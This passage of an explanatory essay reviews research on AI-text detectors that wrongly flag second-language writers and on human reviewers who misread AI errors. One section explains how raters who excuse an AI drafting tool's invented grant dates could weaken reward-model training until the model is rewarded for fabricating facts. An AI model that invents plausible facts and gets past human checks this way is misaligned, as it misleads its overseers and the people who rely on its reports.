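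Those four were not the most accurate detectors. A standard measure of accuracy is the chance that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector with the widest gap scored 0.48, and another of the four scored 0.26, far worse than guessing. The most accurate detector, Desklib, scored 0.99 and treated learners and other students almost identically. Across all 16, more accurate detectors tended to show less bias, with a correlation of about −0.49.

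Predictability doesn't seem to fully explain the detectors' results either. Stowe and colleagues accounted for each essay's perplexity and length, and learner status still made a difference in many systems. They also found that seven systems flagged non-White learners' essays more often than other essays, while only one flagged White learners' essays more often. The White learner group was much smaller (1,221 essays against 9,443), so a gap of the same size would have been harder to detect.

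*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) tested AI-text detectors using 5,138 short essays by 2,569 people, most of them learners of English in Asia, and parallel essays that 12 language models wrote in the role of similar writers. Proficiency and language environment (whether someone uses English as a native, second or foreign language) affected the accuracy of nearly all the detectors. However, the accuracy figure combines missed AI essays with wrongly flagged human essays, so a difference in accuracy doesn't by itself show that learners faced more false accusations. The sample also included only 73 native speakers.

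Li and Wan also show how much a detector's results depend on its threshold. They reproduce figures from an earlier benchmark in which users simply set the threshold at 0.5. At that setting, one detector, GLTR, flagged 99.3% of human texts, while another, Binoculars, flagged none. Claims about bias in AI detectors therefore need to specify the detector and its threshold.

Detectors can also miss AI text more often when it imitates some groups' writing than others'. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open-source detectors on more than 200,000 samples covering age, dialect, formality and other traits, along with AI versions that imitated each group's style. The main disparity was low recall for underrepresented groups, meaning that the detectors caught fewer of the AI texts written in those groups' styles. This is closer to the charity reviewer's mistake than a false accusation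 is, because an AI text gets through when it resembles a particular kind of person's writing. However, the detector gives the text a low score without imagining that person.

### The Czech exception

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the 2023 comparison in Czech and got the opposite result for perplexity. Essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than essays by native schoolchildren. The averages correspond to perplexities of about 32 for the non-native speakers and 24 for the schoolchildren, whereas the same method gave about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones. Al Ali and colleagues attribute the reversal to Czech grammar, whose many word endings give learners more chances to make mistakes. In the learners' essays, the effect of these mistakes outweighed that of a limited vocabulary.

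Al Ali and colleagues also found no systematic bias in three kinds of detector. The simplest, based only on which words a text contained, wrongly flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, a gap that chance could explain. Among advanced writers, it flagged 24.1% of the essays in each group, though each group had only 29. They also concluded that current detectors can work well without relying on perplexity. So neither part of the usual explanation for the 2023 result, that detectors flag predictable writing and that learners write predictably, holds in Czech.

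### The writer or the task?

The same simple detector flagged 80.2% of abstracts from Czech university theses published in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. It had been trained on news, fiction and general non-fiction, which differ from academic abstracts. The difference between native and non-native essays was trivial by comparison.

Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, argues that this is a general problem. Strict instructions, editorial rules and website templates narrow a writer's choices, which can make human text look machine-made. Fairness studies compare groups of writers, but in a sample of 73 papers, Kirichenko found none that measured the effect of these conditions while keeping the source of the text the same. If one group wrote under exam rules and the other didn't, a difference in detector results might come from the exam rules rather than the writers.

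To test how much conditions matter, Kirichenko had language models complete the same 45 tasks in Russian under differently worded instructions, then scored the results for machine-likeness in four ways. Although a machine wrote every text, changing the wording lowered three of the scores and raised the fourth, which came from a language model acting as judge. In one check, removing only the emphasis marks flipped a confident verdict of "machine" to "human".

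The experiment didn't compare native and non-native writers, so it doesn't show how much of the 2023 gap came from the task. But it is a reason to distrust any comparison of writing from a test-preparation forum with writing from an American classroom. This objection applies less to the audit by Stowe and colleagues because all its writers were American school students writing persuasive essays, though they may not all have had the same assignment.

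Detectors may also flag autistic writers more often than others. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut the longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small but statistically significant. Low perplexity doesn't explain it, because the posts from autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average. Posting in an autism forum is only a rough sign that someone is autistic, and the detector is now outdated.

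### Where detectors stand

Detectors can be fair to second-language writers, and some of the better ones come close. Many others still flag these writers somewhat more often than native speakers, and a few are too inaccurate to use on anyone. Kirichenko reports a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas, who tested four detectors on 1,992 excerpts. Open systems mistook up to 78% of human texts for AI. When the auditors allowed at most one false accusation per 200 human texts, only one commercial system could still detect AI text.

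A detector also needs updating as new models come out. Hao trained detectors on GRE-style essays from one OpenAI model at a time. Detectors trained on GPT-4 or one of its close relatives recognised essays from the others in that group well, but did poorly on essays from GPT-5, a 2025 model. A detector trained on essays from all the models did well on every one. A detector's accuracy on last year's models is therefore a poor guide to how many of this year's texts it will miss.

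Second-language writers may face a harder problem when they do use AI to help with their writing. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* describes research abstracts that people wrote and a language model then polished. GPTZero gave these abstracts an average AI probability of 20% when ChatGPT had polished them and 56% when Gemini had. It is unclear whether a flag on such a text is a false positive. The ideas are the person's and some of the wording is the model's, so labeling the text either "human" or "AI" will be partly wrong.

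Aformeziem lists several universities that dropped Turnitin's AI detection, including Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin in Australia in January 2026.

### Why the detectors' mistake doesn't prove the readers'

A perplexity-based detector may misclassify second-language writing as AI-generated because the writing is predictable, while a reader may mistake AI output for second-language writing because the output is awkward or contains mistakes. Awkwardness is nearly the opposite of predictability here, since a language model would give an awkward phrase a low probability.

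This kind of detector, like many readers, treats grammatical mistakes as a sign of a human author. Detectors flagged the TOEFL essays for their plain vocabulary, despite any mistakes in them. So whether or not a detector wrongly flags learners' writing, its results don't show whether people explain away AI errors.

In a small direct comparison, Stowe and colleagues divided 800 texts among three expert annotators. Students had written half of the texts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other half by continuing from the opening words of students' essays. The annotators were right between 45% and 53% of the time and showed no significant bias. All three suspected native speakers slightly more often than learners, whereas most of the software did the reverse. One would expect this if the annotators took learners' errors as a sign of a human author. But each annotator may have seen as few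 as 25 human texts from a given group, so the pattern could easily be chance.

### Reviewers who picture the author

People do suspect second-language writers, and some have explained how they do so. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) analysed 76,453 reviews from 2018 to 2024 for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers don't learn who wrote a paper. Papers with more authors from countries where English is less widely spoken got lower ratings and more complaints about unclear writing, even after the analysis accounted for the reviewers' other comments. These differences shrank only a little after ChatGPT's release, and most of the changes weren't statistically significant. The exception was papers from China, which reviewers no longer rated more harshly than others.

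Lepp and Smith then interviewed 14 people involved in the conference, 13 of whom had a first language other than English. Several said that, as reviewers, they guessed an author's background from wrong tenses, missing plurals and long, clunky sentences. One said that people would assume a Princeton author who made typos "was in a rush", but would put typos in a paper from a university in a non-English-speaking country down to "lower English ability".

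This is the clearest statement in the research of the two causes that the charity reviewer combined. The same typo can suggest a hurried author or a second-language one, depending on what the reader already believes about where the text came from. But the statement is one person's opinion about other reviewers, and Lepp and Smith don't claim that their interviews represent the field.

Some of the reviewers interviewed attributed language errors to an author writing in a second language, then took that background as a reason to expect worse errors in the science. One, who came from China himself, said he tended to grade papers more harshly if he thought the authors were in China. The five-year-olds who heard a foreign speaker say "that am a ball" did better, because they didn't conclude that she was ignorant about toys.

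Grammatical errors have become rarer in submissions since ChatGPT arrived, and some reviewers now treat "GPT style", such as flowery language or the word "delve", as a sign that an author's English is weak. They reason that such authors use ChatGPT more and are less likely to notice its odd phrases. One reviewer said "Damned if you do! Damned if you don't!", admitting that errors used to lower her trust in a paper and that AI style now did the same.

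Like the charity reviewer, these reviewers imagine a second-language writer behind text that looks like AI output. But they imagine that writer using AI, so they don't think AI involvement is less likely. The risk is that a reviewer who assumes a person did the research and ChatGPT only fixed the English has less reason to check whether ChatGPT also supplied a reference. The interviews don't show whether reviewers make that assumption, and the ones who spoke about AI style said it made them more wary of the paper.

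A misconduct panel can treat a student's efforts to write in a second language as evidence of AI use. Aformeziem describes a student at an English university who told such a panel that, as a non-native speaker, they had searched Google for synonyms. The panel recorded this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The official ombudsman for higher education partly upheld the student's complaint, finding among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

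Readers can also suspect AI for reasons that have little to do with an author's background. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found that 4.4% of the reviews suggested an AI had written the book. Those reviewers complained more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation, and some seemed to use "AI-generated" simply to mean generic. The study doesn't show how they would have reacted to a learner's mistakes.

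### The price of no longer excusing errors

If readers sometimes let AI text through because its errors remind them of a second-language writer, telling them to stop making that excuse could catch more AI text, but it would also lead them to wrongly suspect more people who do write in a second language. A small example with invented numbers illustrates this.

An office receives 1,000 reports. Fluent writers wrote 700, second-language writers 200 and an AI 100. A manager accuses the sender of using AI whenever a report reads as generic, unless it also contains errors typical of language learners. In that case, she assumes a second-language writer wrote it and lets it pass.

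| Source | Reports | Generic, without learner-like errors | Generic, with learner-like errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent writers | 700 | 35 | 0 |
| Second-language writers | 200 | 10 | 30 |
| AI | 100 | 50 | 10 |

While she makes the excuse, she catches 50 of the 100 AI reports and wrongly accuses 45 people. Her false-positive rate is 5% for both fluent writers (35 of 700) and second-language writers (10 of 200).

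Suppose she stops excusing errors and accuses everyone who sends a generic report. She catches 10 more AI reports but wrongly accuses 30 more people, all second-language writers. Their false-positive rate rises from 5% to 20%, while the rate for fluent writers doesn't change. By excusing errors, she had missed some AI reports but kept her rule fair to second-language writers.

The trade-off looks better if the AI makes more learner-like errors, as ChatGPT did when researchers asked it to write like a weak student. If 40 of the 60 generic AI reports contained such errors, the manager would catch 40 more by dropping the excuse, with the same 30 new false accusations. One in five of the second-language writers would still face an accusation, though an office that counted only its totals might call the result an improvement.

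The harm also depends on what she does with a suspicious report. If she checks its figures and references instead of accusing the sender, the 30 second-language writers lose very little, and she might find an error in their reports too.

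## What this means for people who oversee AI

The manager with 1,000 reports, curl's security team, journal editors, forum moderators and researchers who pay strangers online to label data all receive some items from people and some from an AI, often without labels, so they have to guess who wrote each one. A reviewer who checks the output of her own office's drafting tool knows a machine wrote it, but she can still be too lenient about an error or mistaken about its cause.

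Several experiments directly test how knowing a text's origin affects readers, or how well people predict an AI's next mistake. But none planted learner-like errors in AI output and asked readers to explain them, so applying the results to imagined authors is an inference. The experiments on origin also used emails, summaries and short persuasive texts, and results might differ for code or peer reviews.

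### Readers who don't think of AI

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested whether people consider possible AI use when nobody mentions it. They asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you from a friend or an application for a nanny job. ChatGPT had written all the emails. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence, which the researchers combined into one standardised score.

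| What participants learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it unaided | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex or a chatbot may have written it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who learned nothing about the email's origin judged Alex as favourably as people who believed Alex had written every word. Zhu and Molnar treat the impression of an uncertain reader as a weighted average:

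impression when uncertain = P(human) × impression if human + P(AI) × impression if AI

Using the scores, the formula gives a P(AI) of about 19% for the readers in the third row and roughly zero for the readers who learned nothing.

Zhu and Molnar find the 19% surprisingly low, since 46% of participants had used a chatbot for a message in the previous two weeks. That comparison is a little unfair because participants had done so on only 2.25 of the 14 days on average. One in five may therefore be a reasonable guess for any single message, but zero is harder to defend. Participants estimated on average that 32% of Americans used chatbots for messages at least weekly, so they knew AI writing was common but didn't apply that base rate.

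*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a second experiment seven months later, with 654 people and new material such as text messages and a dating profile, gave the same result. Participants who often sent AI-written messages themselves were no more suspicious than the rest. Molnar told Dolan that university teachers are much warier. Editors and programmers who have reviewed many AI submissions may be too, so these results probably overstate how trusting they are.

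The emails were also well written, so readers had no errors to explain. They seem to have assumed a human author from the start. If the charity reviewer does the same, she already has a human author in mind when she reaches the odd phrase in the flood report, and the phrase only affects what kind of person she imagines.

### What a label changes

A label corrects mistakes about who wrote a text, but it can also make readers mark the text down for reasons unrelated to its quality. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, showed online workers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which was better. Some pairs had no labels, some had correct labels, and some had swapped labels. The table gives the share of votes for the text a person actually wrote.

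| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing an encyclopedia introduction | 49% | 65% | 32% |
| Summarising a news article | 45% | 61% | 24% |
| Arguing for a position | 49% | 64% | 32% |

Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the AI texts and were close to chance at telling them from the human ones. With labels, they preferred whichever texts were labelled human. If the labels had only helped them notice real faults in the AI texts, swapping the labels should not have reversed their preferences.

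We can't tell from these votes whether people gave extra credit to "human" or took credit away from "AI", because the two labels always appeared together. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that people take credit away from "AI", since participants judged Alex no more favorably when told that Alex had written the email than when told nothing. But those participants were judging Alex, whom they called lazy and insincere for using a chatbot. A reviewer might think her colleague is lazy for using a chatbot and still not check the grant dates any more carefully.

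Neither experiment varied the number of errors, so neither can show whether the AI label made judges less forgiving of errors or lowered their ratings of all texts equally. If judges became less forgiving, the label would lower the ratings of flawed texts more than those of clean ones.

One experiment suggests that labelling text as AI-written can make readers interpret it less charitably. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) analysed data from 59 Mandarin speakers who read short dialogues. In one, somebody says they ate fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" Participants were less likely to take such replies as ironic if they believed an AI companion had written them, though they sometimes still did. Taking a false statement as ironic gives the speaker a reason for saying it, much as imagining a human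 author gives a reason for an AI's error.

Rao and colleagues also report that, in the earlier recordings of brain responses, grammatical errors produced a larger P600 when they were attributed to a language model than when they were attributed to a human. They conclude that readers expect a language model to write correct grammar but to be unreliable about facts. A reviewer with those expectations would start with a better explanation of the errors than one who imagines a tired colleague. However, a reviewer who expects wrong facts might check them or stop being bothered by them, and the recordings don't show which.

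### Expecting a machine to fail like a person

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, explain why the way people make mistakes is a poor guide to the way machines do. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and more often when they are tired or distracted. Someone who makes one calculus mistake will usually make others, and will often admit to not knowing the subject. Schneier and Sanders argue that a language model's errors are spread more evenly across topics, and that the model sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

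Their essay makes an argument without experimental evidence, and its examples come from models that are now old. It also mentions errors that do follow a pattern, such as losing track of the middle of a long document. A reviewer can't safely assume that AI errors are random or that they follow a tired person's pattern, so she has to find out what pattern her particular tool's errors follow.

People seem to start by assuming that AI finds the same problems hard as people do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, collected 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants still predicted that it would do worse on those problems. Difficulty affected their predictions for ChatGPT about half as much as their predictions for a person, so they had adjusted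 somewhat, but it should have had no effect. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux call this *human projection* and compare it to a native speaker taking a foreigner's basic grammar mistakes as a sign of poor education. In both cases, the judge assumes that what is easy for people like her is easy for everyone.

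Projection can make people too lenient as well as too harsh. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Some answers were on a related subject, like telling someone who asked which car seat to buy where to install one. Others were stranger, like answering the same question with advice on baby food. Parents had rated the two kinds equally useless, but the stranger ones reduced trust in the chatbot 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the more human-looking ones.

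A wrong year in a grant date is the kind of error a person might make. This evidence suggests that a reviewer who knows a machine wrote the report would judge the machine less harshly for that error than for a bizarre one, even if both were equally useless to her and the wrong year was more likely to recur.

People also expect an AI's abilities to be correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that they kept this expectation even after seeing evidence against it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples. In one, people saw a model get an economics question right and became more confident that it could do basic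 arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

Vafa and colleagues used these examples to simulate how people would judge eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when wrong answers did little harm. It came last when wrong answers were so harmful that a user would need to be 99% confident before relying on the model. But the best and worst scores at that threshold differed only slightly (0.392 and 0.379), and all eight models are obsolete. The examples of mistaken generalisation are stronger evidence than the ranking.

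### Are people harder on machines?

Research on *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they outperform people, predicts that people will judge AI errors harshly rather than leniently. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done, and bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. The model was more accurate in all five studies, but people who had first seen its forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's.

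People lost much less confidence in human forecasts after watching a person make larger mistakes, and the drop was significant in only one of four studies. Similarly, *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people excused human mistakes more readily than equivalent mistakes by a machine. If that holds for AI text, imagining a human author would lead evaluators to excuse an error mainly when they don't know that an AI wrote the text.

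Later results are less one-sided. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It varied with the subject and with what researchers called the AI. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes another review, of more than 160 studies, which found that people preferred AI for tasks that they thought it did better than humans and that didn't need a personal touch. Many people might see looking up grant dates as one of those tasks.

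Aversion to AI advice was still common in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected the AI's correct advice (about 45%) more often than they accepted its wrong advice. But people who reject good advice aren't necessarily good at spotting bad advice, and the experiment didn't test whether people miss errors that the AI fails to flag.

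Algorithm aversion also concerns how much people rely on a source, which is different from how they explain its errors. The charity reviewer could lose faith in the drafting tool and still check its next report for the kinds of mistakes a tired colleague would make.

People can judge an AI strictly and still hold it to a human standard, as an experiment on safety checks shows. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, had people rate a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. They gave lower ratings when it missed someone in plain sight than when it missed someone hard to see, so they were more forgiving of mistakes a human might make. Their ratings depended most on where the person stood in relation to the tracks. Although an instruction video had told participants that the AI couldn't assess danger and only had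 to find people, they seem to have judged it partly as they would a train driver.

Some people still blame a human when they know an AI made the error. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), about 12% of reactions to a chatbot's factual error blamed human error, such as unclear input, and another 18% called the error minor. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) blamed the user or the programmer, and the more experienced ones often pointed to poor prompting. But in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about an AI that chose harmful means to a user's harmless goal, and they blamed the AI far more than the user (78 to 45).

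When there is no human author to blame for an AI's error, some people blame the operator instead. They may be right, since the operator's prompt can cause errors. But a reviewer who assumes her prompt is at fault without checking will rewrite it, and may never learn, for example, that the tool invents dates whatever she types.

*Who's Sorry Now* also reports that people were more willing to use the chatbot again after a "factual error" than after a "hallucination", the usual term for something a model has made up. The study used different examples for each, so the label alone may not explain the difference. But a reviewer could give a wrong grant date either label, and she chooses one when she decides what caused the error.

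### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose the charity's drafting tool writes 40 reports a year from project files. Twelve of those files are missing the grant's signing date, and each time the tool fills in a plausible but wrong year. The reviewer happens to know the right date in three of these cases.

If she treats those three as slips, she corrects them and the other nine go out uncorrected. If she asks what the three reports had in common, she can see that dates are missing from the project files, search for other files with the same gap, and catch all 12. She can also have someone change the tool to leave a blank when a date is missing. She is equally strict about the three errors in both cases, but she explains them differently.

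A lenient judgement could do further damage if developers use it to train a model. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same request. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and the developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The usual formula is:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−(score of A − score of B)])

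Suppose answer A leaves the date blank because the file doesn't give one, and answer B supplies an invented year in a smoother sentence. If raters prefer A 90% of the time, the formula gives A a lead of about 2.2 points. If they excuse the invented year as a slip and prefer A only 55% of the time, the lead shrinks to about 0.2, so training does little to discourage inventing dates. If fewer than half prefer A, B gets the higher score and training encourages inventing dates.

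In this example, the harm comes from raters excusing the error. A rater who thinks a model "mistyped" the year but still marks the answer down gives the right signal despite the wrong diagnosis. The diagnosis matters earlier, when raters decide which facts to look up, because the reward model can't learn from an error they never find. If developers use software to check answers against a record, the result doesn't depend on whether a rater misdiagnoses or excuses the error.

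This last step, from raters' allowances to a model's behaviour, is an inference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that human bias could distort training, but they mean a preference for text that people think a human wrote, and they didn't train a model to test the effect. Raters who compare two AI answers usually know that an AI wrote both, and may be stricter than the example assumes.

### Labels and the law

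Some governments already require labels. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that make text and image generators to mark the output in a form software can read. Organisations must also disclose when an AI wrote text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these rules, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems longer to add the marks. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on certain kinds of AI content, along with hidden labels in file data.

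These rules would do little for the charity reviewer. The European duty to disclose doesn't cover a report that stays inside the office, and a mark that only software can read helps her only if her word processor displays it. The duty also lapses if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. That is reasonable if the review was thorough, but if the reviewer explained away the errors, the next reader gets them without a label.

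An office can require a label at the top of every AI draft. There is good reason to do so, since readers who get no information apparently don't consider AI at all. But the experiments with swapped labels show that people follow a label even when it is false, so a wrong "human" label would be worse than none. Senders also have a reason not to disclose AI use, because they are penalized when they do. A label that names the likely faults, such as "AI draft: dates and references not checked", might make readers suspicious of the text rather than the sender. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tested such a label.

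When items can't be reliably labelled as human or AI, an organisation could remind evaluators that some may come from an AI. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, a reminder moved readers' impressions about a fifth of the way towards those of readers who knew a chatbot had been used. The reminder would also shift impressions of messages that people wrote themselves, and second-language writers might be suspected disproportionately.

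### Feedback and a less human tool

Czech participants got better at recognising AI text when they were told after each judgement whether they were right. It is less clear that feedback corrects people's ideas about where an AI fails. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 maths problems, one at a time, to ChatGPT or a person, and told them after each one whether the solver they chose had got it right. The best policy was to give ChatGPT only the problems that people found hard. After all 60 rounds, 34% of participants who had worked with a human-like version of ChatGPT still chose the AI for every problem.

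Presenting the AI as less human helped more. One group saw a human-like version that had a name and seemed to type its answers. Another group saw the same performance from a "black box" with no name or typing effect, which the researchers described without making it the subject of active verbs. Only 15% of the black-box group chose the AI for everything, and 73% found the best policy, compared with 55% of the group that saw the human-like version. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, removing a drafting tool's first name takes almost no effort, and this is the only remedy here that an experiment has tested against something close to the habit of imagining a human author.

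Feedback is also hard to get at work. The reviewer learns about a wrong date only if someone who knows the right one complains. An office could check every date in a random sample of finished reports and show her which errors she missed. She would learn about the tool's errors as well as her own, but someone would need time to do the checking.

### Writing down the cause and comparing outputs

Evaluators could also record what they think caused each flaw, though none of these studies tested whether that improves later judgements. Müller's participants had to explain every rating in writing, and their ratings still depended heavily on a danger the AI wasn't supposed to assess. But the study didn't compare them with people who gave no explanations, and they wrote each explanation after giving the rating, too late to affect it.

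A reviewer's record of an error would be more useful if it included a prediction. "Typing slip" is hard to check, but "typing slip, so the other dates should be right" takes only a few minutes. If two more dates are wrong, the explanation was probably wrong too. The reasons readers give are poor evidence of how they reached a decision, but this check works even if the reviewer has described her own thinking inaccurately, because it tests only whether the next errors appear where she predicted.

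Error records are more useful when someone groups them by source. If 12 reviewers each find one invented date, each may reasonably call it a slip. A colleague who compares all 12 entries with the project files can notice that every file lacked a date. Grouping records is easy when the work comes from a known tool. In a mix of human and AI work, it is possible only if several items share a sender, and that sender may be a person who uses AI for some of them.

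Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers. This repetition would annoy a colleague, but it is practical with a model. If the tool gives 2017, 2018 and 2021 as the signing date of the same grant agreement, the reviewer has good reason to think it is guessing. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the date is right, because a model can give the same wrong year every time. The reviewer can only confirm the date by checking the signed agreement.
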